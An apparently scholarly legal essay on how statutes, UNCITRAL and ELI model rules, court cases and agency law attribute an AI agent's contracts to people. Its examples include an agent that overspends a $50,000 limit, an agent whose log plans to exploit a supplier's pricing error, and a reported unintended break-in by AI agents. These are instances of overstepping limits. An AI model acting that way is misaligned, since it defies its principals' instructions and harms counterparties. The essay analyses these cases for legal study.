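Article 14 of the United Nations' 2005 Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts has a similar rule for human error. It lets a person who makes an input error withdraw the part of the message that contains it, if the other side's automated system gave her no way to correct it. She must notify the other side as soon as possible and must not have received any material benefit from the goods. UETA, by contrast, lets her avoid the effect of the whole erroneous record.

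Both rules protect only humans who deal with machines. A purchasing clerk who typed an extra zero could use them, but the clerk's company could not if its AI agent made the same mistake. The difference exists because a company can test its software and cap what it can spend before deploying it, whereas a clerk filling in someone else's web form has to use the form as it is.

### The UN texts

Under article 12 of the 2005 Convention, drafted by the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), a contract is not invalid solely because no human reviewed an automated system's actions or the resulting contract. The Convention applies only when the parties have their places of business in different countries. Article 11 treats a website open to everyone as an invitation to make offers, unless the seller clearly indicates that it intends to be bound by any acceptance. Under that rule, the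 supplier's catalogue was an invitation, the AI agent's order was the offer, and the supplier accepted it by confirming.

The Convention contains no general rule on attribution. UNCITRAL had included one in its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which treats a message as a person's own if it came from a system programmed by that person, or on their behalf, to operate automatically. That rule suits a company that writes or commissions its own ordering software, but it is less suited to one that subscribes to an AI agent someone else built and runs. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that the earlier UN texts do not deal adequately with the autonomy of AI, and that differences between national laws obstruct the use of AI in international trade.

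UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 to address such problems. A model law is a template and binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. In its guide to enactment, UNCITRAL (2025) explains the drafters' reasons for each article.

Under Article 1(2), an automated system may be non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. A company therefore cannot avoid the Model Law by pointing out that nobody could have predicted what its language model would do. The drafters recognised unpredictability as the feature that distinguishes AI from other automation, but they avoided the word "autonomous" because it might imply that a system has a will of its own. They avoided "decision" for the same reason and referred to a system's "actions" instead.

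Under Article 5, nobody may deny that a contract is valid on the *sole* ground that no human reviewed or intervened in the actions that formed it. A contract may still fail for other reasons, such as terms that are too uncertain, fraud, or another law that requires a human to take part. The article also protects single actions, such as an insurer's automated rejection of a claim.

Under Article 7, the parties to a contract attribute a system's actions between themselves by any procedure they have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. The article leaves the legal consequences, including liability, to other law.

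How contract law applies sometimes also depends on what a party knew or intended. UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it to work, similar to the approach in the official comment to UETA. The group dropped the idea because national laws vary so much in what they require, and left the matter to judges.

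UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality" and explains that article 7 links their output to a person, to the exclusion of the system. On this approach, an AI agent never holds the power to accept an offer, however freely it chooses the terms. It can only carry out acts that exercise its user's power. UNCITRAL assumes this rather than arguing for it. The drafters wanted rules that would let existing contract law work with AI, and that law held only people and organisations responsible.

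Under Article 10, a party does not escape the consequences of breaking the law solely because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise. The rule covers a failure to perform a contract as well as, for example, a breach of data protection law. The drafters had considered requiring a system's operator to make sure that the system complied with the law, but they applied the rule to the contracting parties instead because the operator may be a third party.

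The overview of the status of its texts that UNCITRAL (2026) published in April has no column for the Model Law and so lists no enactments of it. Some country may still have enacted it, but the omission suggests that few courts, if any, have yet applied it. When UNCITRAL adopted the new Model Law, more than 90 countries had already enacted the 1996 one, and the 2005 Convention was in force in 18.

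The rules may reach national law by another route. In a May 2026 note, UNCITRAL's secretariat (2026) set out a draft that would combine six UNCITRAL texts on electronic commerce, including the Convention and the Model Law. It also raised the possibility of extending the Model Law's attribution rule beyond contracts, as a default for any message an automated system generates in the course of trade.

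### The parts order under articles 7 and 8

Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier are in a country that has enacted the whole Model Law. Under article 5, the order is not invalid just because nobody read it. Under article 7, a court would first check whether the parties had agreed on a procedure for attributing orders. The terms of the ordering site might provide, for example, that any order placed with a customer's login is treated as the customer's. If there is no such term, the order is attributed to the manufacturer, because it used the agent to buy parts.

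The company might reply that it used the agent for the purpose of placing orders up to $50,000, and not for this one. The guide makes that argument difficult because UNCITRAL intends courts to identify the user objectively, and the user need not have known about each operation of the system. Article 7 also expressly makes the company's surprise irrelevant to attribution.

The company's better chance is article 8, on unexpected actions. UNCITRAL made this article optional because some participants thought that existing law was sufficient and that a special rule might interfere with it. Where it applies, the order remains the manufacturer's act, but the supplier cannot rely on it if two conditions hold:

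1. The manufacturer could not reasonably have expected the order.
2. The supplier knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it.

The first condition depends on what the manufacturer could *reasonably* have expected, not on what it actually expected. A court would consider the kind of transaction, the usual practice between the parties and perhaps what the company had learned about how the system worked. A company that relies on a written instruction and puts no spending cap on the login may have trouble showing that it could not reasonably have expected an overspend.

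The second condition protects the supplier, which could not see the instruction. The results therefore depend heavily on the facts:

| Facts | Could the manufacturer reasonably have expected the order? | Should the supplier have known that it didn't? | Can the supplier rely on the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier knows of no limit, and orders of $80,000 are common in the trade | Probably | No | Yes |
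| The manufacturer has told the supplier about the $50,000 limit | Arguable, since the login still worked above it | Probably | Only if the overspend was reasonably foreseeable |
| A fault turns an order for 80 valves into one for 80,000, from a customer that has never bought more than 100 | Probably not | Yes | No |

In the original example, the manufacturer probably has to pay. Telling suppliers about the limit would improve its position, but article 8 would not fully protect it, because both conditions have to hold. The manufacturer might still be helped by the law of mistake or by an agreement between the parties, such as the rules of a trading platform that reverses erroneous trades, since the article preserves both.

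Article 8 does not specify what happens to the $50,000 that the agent had permission to spend. The agent placed one order, which suggests that the supplier can rely on all of it or none. However, UNCITRAL explains that a party can also use the article to resist particular terms, so the manufacturer might try to contest only the quantity. The Model Law also does not specify which side has to prove what each expected.

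### Digital assistants for consumers

A consumer has much less opportunity than a manufacturer to test software or negotiate with its supplier. The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit organisation, has drafted rules for this situation. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) records that the Institute's fellows adopted them on 15 April that year. The rules have no legal force unless legislators take them up. *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* outlines rules on the design of assistants, their supply to consumers and the supplier's liability to third parties, as well as attribution.

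Article 22 of these rules limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations, according to the summary in the Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*. If a woman asks her assistant to buy a pair of running shoes and it buys forty pairs, article 7 of the UN Model Law would attribute the order to her. Even if her country had adopted article 8, the shop could still rely on the order if it had no reason to know of the error. The Institute's approach would let her challenge the attribution itself and deny that the order was hers.

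That is good for the woman but less good for the shop, which may have packed forty pairs in good faith. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders at the webinar. She also questioned whether treating assistants as tools really differs from treating them as agents, given how closely they resemble agents in the rules. Her point has some force, because limiting attribution when an assistant behaves unexpectedly resembles the rule that an employee binds the employer only within certain limits, and ordinary tools need no such rule. The provisions on the supplier's liability to third parties may answer part of the fairness concern, if they let the shop recover its loss from the company that supplied the assistant.

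### Who is "the person who uses the system"?

Article 7's phrase is clear when one company writes, runs and benefits from its own software, but less clear when the developer, the deployer and the user are different parties. An AI company might build the model behind the purchasing agent, a procurement platform might turn it into a service, and the manufacturer might subscribe and type in what it needs. All three use an AI system for some purpose.

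UNCITRAL attributes an action to the person with the strongest link to it, considering all the circumstances. The guide lists factors that may matter: who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, what kind of contract it was, and what the parties and the trade usually do. In the parts order, the platform may have deployed the agent, and it shares control with the manufacturer, which sets the budget. But the manufacturer wanted the parts and would receive them, so the order is very likely the manufacturer's. UNCITRAL also explains that operating a system does not make someone its user for this purpose. If the manufacturer has to pay for the parts, it can still bring any claim it has against the platform.

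This works for most purchases, but some are harder. Suppose a customer asks an online grocer's shopping assistant to restock her kitchen, and it chooses an expensive brand of olive oil. The customer wanted groceries, but the grocer controls the assistant and profits from the choice. Since article 7 attributes each action separately, a court could treat the order as the customer's and the confirmation as the grocer's, even though the same system produced both. It could also attribute the choice of oil to the grocer. The listed factors have no order of priority, so the grocer cannot be sure how a court would rule when filling the order.

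Another approach is to put the risk on the operator. Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), one of the drafters of the European Law Institute's rules, lists this among twelve guiding principles for automated decision-making, alongside a separate principle on attribution. An operator is often easier to identify than a user, and can more easily repair the system. But if the operator therefore became the contracting party, a procurement platform would be buying valves it had no use for. It makes more sense to attribute the order to the manufacturer and decide separately whether the platform should compensate the manufacturer.

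UETA is similarly unclear. The official comments refer in one place to the person "operating or programing the machine" and in another to its programming *and* use. In 1999 the carmaker in the Commission's example could easily have been both programmer and user. The Act's introduction is more helpful because it describes the machine's actions as binding its user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* accordingly uses UETA as guidance on whether consumers are responsible when their shopping agents buy the wrong thing.

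The Uniform Law Commission could clarify the point by revising the Act, but it shows little sign of planning to. None of the seven new committees it announced in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* concerns UETA, and its *Study Committees* page lists one on state governments' use of AI but none on electronic agents. Others think the existing law needs more support. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* presents a paper by Bridget McCormack, who heads that arbitration body, and the law professor David Hoffman, with the claim that "agentic commerce needs legal infrastructure" in its title.

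For now, companies can remove much of the uncertainty by agreeing in advance how the login, account or digital key used to place an order determines whose order it is. Article 7 gives such an agreement priority. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes a project with UNCITRAL, due to run until March 2027, to draft standard terms for businesses and consumers. Standard terms will help a manufacturer and a supplier that already trade with each other, but they will be less useful when two AI agents deal with each other for the first time on the open web, unless a platform has made both sides accept its rules.

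## Whose act is it, according to the courts?

Courts dealt with contracts made by machines decades before legislatures wrote rules about electronic agents. The judges mostly asked which person or company should bear the consequences of what the machine did. Their answers were fairly consistent, but they gave different reasons, and some of those reasons fit AI agents badly.

### A ticket machine and an insurer's computer

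*Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English Court of Appeal decision, concerned an automatic car park. A notice outside gave the charges. When Francis Thornton drove up to the entrance, a light turned from red to green and a machine pushed out a ticket. The ticket mentioned conditions displayed inside the building, one of which excluded the company's liability for injuries to customers. When Thornton came back for his car, he was seriously injured in an accident that was half his own fault. The trial judge awarded him about £3,600, and the company appealed, relying on the exclusion.

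The company lost. Lord Denning reasoned that it had made its offer through the notice and the machine that stood ready to issue tickets, and that Thornton accepted by driving up to the entrance. The contract was complete by the time he could read the ticket, so the ticket could not add terms to it. Denning remarked that objecting to the machine would have no effect. The other two judges agreed that the condition did not bind Thornton, mainly because the company had done too little to draw his attention to it.

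Nobody in *Thornton* doubted that a machine could conclude a contract for its owner. On Denning's account, the human intention came before the transaction, when the company switched the machine on and waited for customers. But the company had also chosen the terms, as a vending machine's owner does, so the case leaves open what happens when an AI agent negotiates them, for example by agreeing to drop a condition that a driver asks about.

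A year later the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit decided *State Farm v Bockhorst* (1972). Bockhorst had an accident after his car insurance lapsed for non-payment. He then paid the premium, and State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. State Farm denied that it had to cover him, and complained that holding a company responsible for its computer's actions would show a distaste for modern business practices.

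The court disagreed, reasoning that a computer acts only on the information and directions that human programmers supply. It added, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." The court blamed the reinstatement on the errors and oversights of State Farm's own people and held that it bound the company.

That reasoning is out of date as a description of AI agents. Nobody at the manufacturer or the AI developer directed the agent to order $80,000 worth of parts, and the one relevant direction was not to spend more than $50,000. But the result in *Bockhorst* doesn't depend on the claim about programmers. State Farm had chosen to let a computer issue reinstatements without anyone checking them, and its customer received what looked like an ordinary decision by his insurer. Both points also apply to a company that deploys an AI agent.

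### Quoine v B2C2

Both sides used software in *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 was a market maker there, a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell. Its trading program worked without human involvement. Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had written most of the program.

The program normally based its prices on other orders on the exchange. Boonen also gave it fallback prices for when there were too few orders to use, and he made them so extreme that B2C2 was unlikely to lose money on them. The fallback price for selling one ether, a cryptocurrency, was 10 bitcoin, while the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

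On 19 April 2017 this happened:

1. Quoine had failed to update some of its systems, so its own market-making program lost its feed of prices from other exchanges and stopped placing orders.
2. With few orders left, B2C2's program switched to its fallback prices.
3. Quoine's software calculated that certain customers who had traded with borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether on their behalf to close their positions.
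4. B2C2's offers were the best ones available, so the customers paid about 250 times the market price.

B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, then worth about $3.7 million. At the market price it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows it. If the other side merely ought to have known, a court can still set the contract aside if that side behaved unconscionably. The Singapore courts had earlier applied the rule to human buyers in *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall*. An online shop listed laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854, and six friends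 ordered 1,606 of them overnight. The court found that the friends knew the price was an error and held the contracts void.

In *Quoine*, no human knew about the trades as they happened. The programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so four of the five judges decided to look at what the programmer knew from the writing of the program until the contract was made. They asked whether Boonen, when he set the price of 10 bitcoin, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

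The majority concluded that he did not. Boonen had wanted to protect B2C2 in an unusual market, and the trial judge had believed him. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work normally, but had not been mistaken about a term of the contract. Quoine was therefore liable to B2C2 for breach of contract.

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought it artificial to search a programmer's mind for knowledge of trades that no one had foreseen. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and their circumstances. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and he thought this was enough for a court to set the trades aside.

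### A system with no trading rule

The majority's approach worked in *Quoine* because Boonen had typed in the price himself. The trial judge compared the programs to a robot assembling a car and to a kitchen blender. He left aside computers that might be said to have minds of their own, so the decision doesn't settle how the law of mistake applies to AI agents.

Suppose a supplier's website lists a valve at $8 instead of $800. A manufacturer has told its AI agent to look for good prices, and the agent buys 500 valves for $4,000. The agent's log contains the line "price is probably a typing error, order before they correct it". Nobody at the manufacturer reads the log until the supplier complains.

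The supplier would struggle to find a programmer whose knowledge helps its case. The developer's engineers trained a general model months earlier and never thought about valves. The manufacturer's staff wrote an instruction that any honest buyer might follow. The supplier would probably fail on the majority's test, even though the log contains a sentence that would have lost the case for a human buyer.

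A court could adapt the test by looking at the deployer or user instead of the programmer. The test would then cover a company that told its agent to look for pricing errors, because the company planned to profit from other people's mistakes, but not the manufacturer, which had no such plan. Companies would also benefit from giving vague instructions and not reading the logs.

Alternatively, a court could treat the log as the manufacturer's knowledge, as the law often does with what employees know. But the court would then have to treat the agent's text as a kind of knowledge, and the text may not reliably record why the agent acted. An agent might also buy the valves without writing anything about the price.

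Lord Mance's approach avoids these difficulties because it doesn't depend on what the agent or anyone else was thinking. A reasonable buyer would see that $8 is a mistaken price for an $800 valve. The optional rule on unexpected actions in the UNCITRAL Model Law also relies partly on what the other side *should* have known. But Lord Mance's approach makes trading less certain. A court would have to decide how wrong a price has to be, and firms on a fast exchange may already have resold what they bought. This uncertainty is a serious problem in a market with thousands of trades a minute, but a smaller one for a purchase of valves still in the warehouse.

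### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) involved much less money. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt looked on the airline's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the website's chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page that ruled out bereavement discounts after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

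British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online, ordered Air Canada to pay a customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of it against another.

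The tribunal reached this conclusion without knowing what kind of software the chatbot was, because Air Canada had provided no information about it. Whether it ran on a language model or a list of stock answers made no difference. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, supports the tribunal's view. She doubts that anybody dealing with a shopping bot on Amazon's site would distinguish the bot from Amazon. Her point is weaker for an AI agent that writes to a supplier from outside, under its own name, and says it is acting for a customer.

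The tribunal decided *Moffatt* on negligent misrepresentation, so the case does not show that a chatbot's promises bind the company, although people often cite it for that. Under that rule, a business has to compensate a customer who reasonably relied on careless and false information, but it does not have to honour the chatbot's offer. The difference hardly mattered to Moffatt, whose loss was the missing discount. It would matter if a chatbot offered a C$50,000 car for C$1. The buyer might be able to claim the car in contract, if the offer was serious enough to accept, but in negligence he could claim only what he had lost by believing it, such as his fare to the showroom. The ruling also does not bind other courts.

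### Amazon v Perplexity

In all these cases, a business tried to avoid the effects of software it used. *Amazon v Perplexity* is instead about an AI agent that works for the customer on the website of a business that doesn't want it there. FindLaw's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* reproduces the 4 August 2026 opinion of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for its next step. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. Perplexity went ahead, and chose not to use a signal that would have identified the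 Assistant and let Amazon block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, thereby obtained information from a protected computer, and caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order made before trial) that barred the Assistant from customers' accounts. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity entered those accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

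In the appeal, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a user's address and card details at the checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop. Amazon replied that Safari does not choose what to do next, and that Perplexity's servers were directing the Assistant. At the hearing, according to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user may instead be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to go in. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

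The court decided that Amazon was unlikely to succeed. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person, which includes a company.
2. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot be the one that accesses Amazon.
3. To access a computer is to enter it.
4. Perplexity's servers exchange data with the user's browser, and only the browser communicates with Amazon's servers.
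5. Therefore the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity does not.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in favour of the accused. If Perplexity's access to Amazon was a crime, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and the court doubted that Congress wanted to make criminals of people who shop with an AI browser. The court vacated the injunction and sent the case back to the district court.

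The step from the fourth point to the fifth is the most doubtful. The route that data takes is reasonable evidence of who enters a computer, but poor evidence of who decides what happens there. Perplexity's servers worked out each click. If Perplexity had also run the browser on its own machines, the court might have ruled differently, even though the user would have made the same request and received the same parcel. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) therefore advises AI companies that agents carry more legal risk when they contact a website from the company's own servers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the outcome might also change if the company had more control over its agent. A procurement service that runs purchasing agents in its own data centre could not safely rely on this decision.

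The court wrote that it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and it did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, such as in tort. It also observed that there was little or no case law on how to assign responsibility for such agents. The court did not address who is bound by a purchase the Assistant makes, although its view that the user is the one shopping is consistent with holding the user to the order.

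The problem is harder when neither the user nor the company wanted the agent to access the computer it accessed. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) connects the ruling with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents a few weeks earlier. In it, Mike Masnick reports a general view that nobody violated the CFAA in the break-in, partly because the Act requires intention and no human had decided to break in. If the agent cannot be the one who accesses a computer, and no person intended the access, the Act may apply to nobody. That could be acceptable in a criminal statute, since people should not go to prison for what they did not intend, but it would be a bad rule for deciding who pays for the damage.

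Amazon asked a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. It argued mainly that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review and that their opinion might dominate an area with little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). This left the August ruling in place, but it is only a prediction, based on the evidence so far, of who would win at trial.

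### May an account holder send an AI agent?

The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon could still regulate access to its site through the terms it agrees with its users. Amazon soon did so against Meta, which had launched Muse, an AI assistant that could shop on other companies' websites, and had declined a request to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September. Users saw a message that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the Conditions of Use, which they had agreed to as customers.

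The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The August ruling depended on the finding that those servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, so new evidence on that point could reopen the question of access. But both of Amazon's moves rely mainly on contract law.

A website operator that loses under anti-hacking law can still win for breach of contract. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ Labs, which collected data from LinkedIn. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that gathering publicly available data was not access without authorization. Later that year the district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and both sides agreed to a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

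Contract terms bind the people who accept them, and in Amazon's case these are primarily its customers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling for Perplexity, but the law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on the same post, asks where it leaves Perplexity's users. He worries that if every website can ban AI agents in its terms, ordinary people may incur liability without knowing it, because few check whether they have permission before visiting a site. But he also acknowledges that Amazon had clearly stated it did not want these visitors, and that website operators need some way to keep out hostile ones.

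A ban of this kind concerns permission and does not by itself take away the customer's power to buy. Suppose a woman's AI agent orders a kettle from a shop whose terms forbid AI agents, and the shop confirms the order without noticing. She has broken the terms, so the shop might close her account or, if it has suffered a loss, sue her, but the sale may still be valid. If the shop wants orders from AI agents to have no effect, it has to write that into its terms, and it would then have no claim to the price of an order it confirmed without noticing that an AI agent had placed it.

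*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) is an economic study of whether shops *should* be able to refuse. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges the account already gives her. She must be able to revoke it. The proxy acts in her name, can do only what she could do herself, and changes only how she uses the account. The right belongs to her and gives the AI agent and its provider no claim of their own against the platform.

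Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements. If the platform controls delegation, it can protect its systems and other people's data. But it can also wait until users and AI companies have spent money adapting an agent to its site and then threaten to shut the agent out, which economists call hold-up. Users and AI companies expect this, so they invest too little. If users control delegation, the threat disappears, but AI companies have too little reason to prevent harm to the platform or to strangers. Under the third arrangement, certified delegation, the platform must admit agents that meet set standards and may refuse the rest.

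Their model divides the gains by Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. An invented example shows why control matters. Suppose a user, an AI company and a platform can together produce a gain of 12, and no smaller group can produce anything because the platform can block the agent. Each then gets 4. Now suppose the user has a right to delegate, so she and the AI company could secure 6 without the platform's cooperation. The user and the AI company then get 5 each, and the platform gets 2. The total is still 12, but the user and the AI company now have more to gain from making the agent work well.

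Certification would require, among other things, clear authorization by the user, auditable records, limits on how fast the agent sends requests, and restraint in collecting data. An independent examiner could then check some of Amazon's objections to Muse as questions of fact. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta maintains that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. Zhang and Xu accept that platforms have legitimate reasons to care about such things, but nothing in their list of requirements clearly covers this objection. A safety certificate would not resolve it, because the dispute is about who profits from the customer's attention.

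The study argues for what the law ought to be. Its simulations use assumed values and do not measure any real platform, and its authors expect the best arrangement to vary. User control looks better where most of the value comes from the user and the agent, and platform control looks better where an agent could expose other people's private data, as on a social network. This seems a sensible way to divide the cases, since a customer's agent poses less risk at an online shop than on a site that holds her friends' messages.

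### The pattern across the cases

Each court attributed what the machine did to a person or company. None seriously considered that the machine might have a power of its own, and only the Ninth Circuit gave a reason, based on the wording of one statute. The cases are therefore good evidence of what present law allows, but they are little help in deciding whether an AI agent *could* hold a role.

The courts' reasons also point to different people when several parties are involved in one system. Looking for the source of the computer's directions, as in *Bockhorst*, might lead to the developer. Asking who put the system in front of the public, as in *Moffatt*, leads to the deployer. The Ninth Circuit considered whose browser made the connection, which led it to the user. Earlier courts did not have to choose, because State Farm and B2C2 were each developer, deployer and user at once.

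No one in these cases was trying to escape a contract because an AI agent had exceeded its user's instructions, as the manufacturer would be with its $80,000 order. The closest case is *Bockhorst*, where State Farm had to honour a reinstatement it did not want because it had let its computer deal with customers unsupervised. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer would have to pay for the parts. It might reply that an order by a human buyer who overstepped the same limit would not always have bound it, and that it should not be worse off for using software.

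## Can an AI system be an agent in the sense of agency law?

That reply comes from agency law. Suppose a human buyer had ordered the $80,000 of parts despite the same $50,000 limit. A US court would ask whether she had actual authority, meaning authority the company really gave her, and she did not. It would then ask whether she had apparent authority, meaning that something the company said or did led the supplier to reasonably believe she could place the order. If she had neither, the company would usually owe nothing under the contract. The manufacturer would like a court to ask the same two questions about its software.

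### The elements of agency

American courts often take these rules from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by a private organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not a statute, but the Ninth Circuit has applied it as the federal common law of agency, as the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) records. The definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) has these elements:

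- The principal shows the agent that it agrees to the agent acting for it.
- The agent agrees to do so.
- The agent acts on the principal's behalf.
- The agent acts subject to the principal's control.
- The relationship is fiduciary, which means that the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit.
- The principal and the agent are both persons.

The manufacturer's AI agent easily meets some of these requirements. The company showed its agreement by setting up the software and giving it a login, and the parts the software ordered were for the company. The company can also instruct, restrict and switch off the software, which is more control than it has over most employees. The software's agreement is harder to establish. The Restatement accepts outward signs of assent, and an AI agent gives one when it answers "I'll order the valves today", but whether that sign means anything is the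 same dispute as whether software can promise.

The duty of loyalty bars an agent from taking benefits from third parties in connection with the principal's business, competing with the principal, or using the principal's confidential information for anyone else. The agent must also stay within its actual authority and follow lawful instructions. Software can comply with all these rules, but that doesn't mean it has a duty to.

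An AI system cannot currently be an agent in the sense of agency law, because the law requires agents to be persons. According to the Restatement's official commentary, quoted in Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". The commentary classifies programs, "at present", as instrumentalities of the people who use them. Kleinberger's (2011) textbook on agency likewise excludes machines and programs, even when they serve as intermediaries. The Restatement defines persons as individuals, government bodies, and any other entities with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. An AI system would qualify as a person if a legislature gave it that capacity, but not through skill at purchasing alone.

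Powell thinks the commentary is out of date. Its drafters relied on a 2000 article by Joseph Sommer, who argued that a programmed machine owes no duties, has no will beyond its programming, cannot be a party to a lawsuit and has no interests of its own. Powell replies that this describes software that follows fixed rules, not systems that can deal with situations nobody anticipated, and reads the commentary's words "at present" as leaving room for change. But Powell answers only the point about will. That point is weaker for an AI agent that picks its own suppliers, but making software more capable does not by itself give it legal duties or allow it to be sued.

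Agency law otherwise sets few limits on who can be an agent. Under the Restatement, any person may ordinarily have the power to change someone else's legal relations, and the person's own legal capacity affects only how far she becomes liable. A parent can send a twelve-year-old to buy a bicycle on the parent's account, and the purchase binds the parent even though the child could have cancelled a purchase of her own. The law therefore already lets an agent bind others without being fully answerable for it, but the agent must be a person.

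### An instrumentality with apparent authority

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who was the Restatement's Reporter, or chief drafter, takes the same position on today's AI. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), which Mik reviews, DeMott calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". She denies that it is the legal agent of either, because there is no consensual relationship between two persons, however independently the AI works. Mik's summary adds that an agent must have its own assets because it is liable for losses, but this is a weak reason, since a penniless employee can be an agent.

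DeMott also warns against borrowing from agency law selectively, because its terms get their meaning from detailed rules. For instance, a company might call its software an agent to benefit from limits on authority but ignore the rules on loyalty.

DeMott would still base liability on apparent authority when a company presents a "non-person tool" to others as acting for it. A supplier cannot know what instructions an AI agent received or whether it is malfunctioning, so the supplier should be able to rely on what the company let it see. The Restatement's wording leaves some room for this because it describes apparent authority as a power of "an agent or other actor", though the drafters probably had persons in mind.

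Mik doubts that this would work. Apparent authority requires the customer to see two entities, a principal and somebody acting for it, but the tribunal in *Moffatt* saw only one. Customers cannot see a second entity if the software runs in the background, and when one AI agent deals with another, there may be nobody on either side to see one. Mik also thinks the doctrine may be unnecessary, because the user of a tool is already liable for what it does.

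That answer works well for deciding whether anybody is liable, but less well for deciding which orders the user has to honour. If the user of a tool had to honour everything it did, the manufacturer would be just as liable for an $8 million order as for an $80,000 one. Contract law has other limits, such as the rules on mistake, but apparent authority deals directly with what the supplier had reason to believe.

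If AI agents were legal agents, the rule of imputed knowledge would also apply, under which a principal has notice of what its agent knows if the facts are material to the agent's duties. DeMott warns that a company might then count as knowing every material fact that its AI agent had processed or inferred. Suppose the purchasing agent reads 40,000 supplier documents in a night, and one of them mentions that a valve model cracks in the cold. The manufacturer fits these valves in its machines, and one of the valves bursts the following winter. It seems harsh to treat the company as having known, since no human buyer could have read so much. But it would also be odd if companies could avoid knowing about defects by having software do all their reading.

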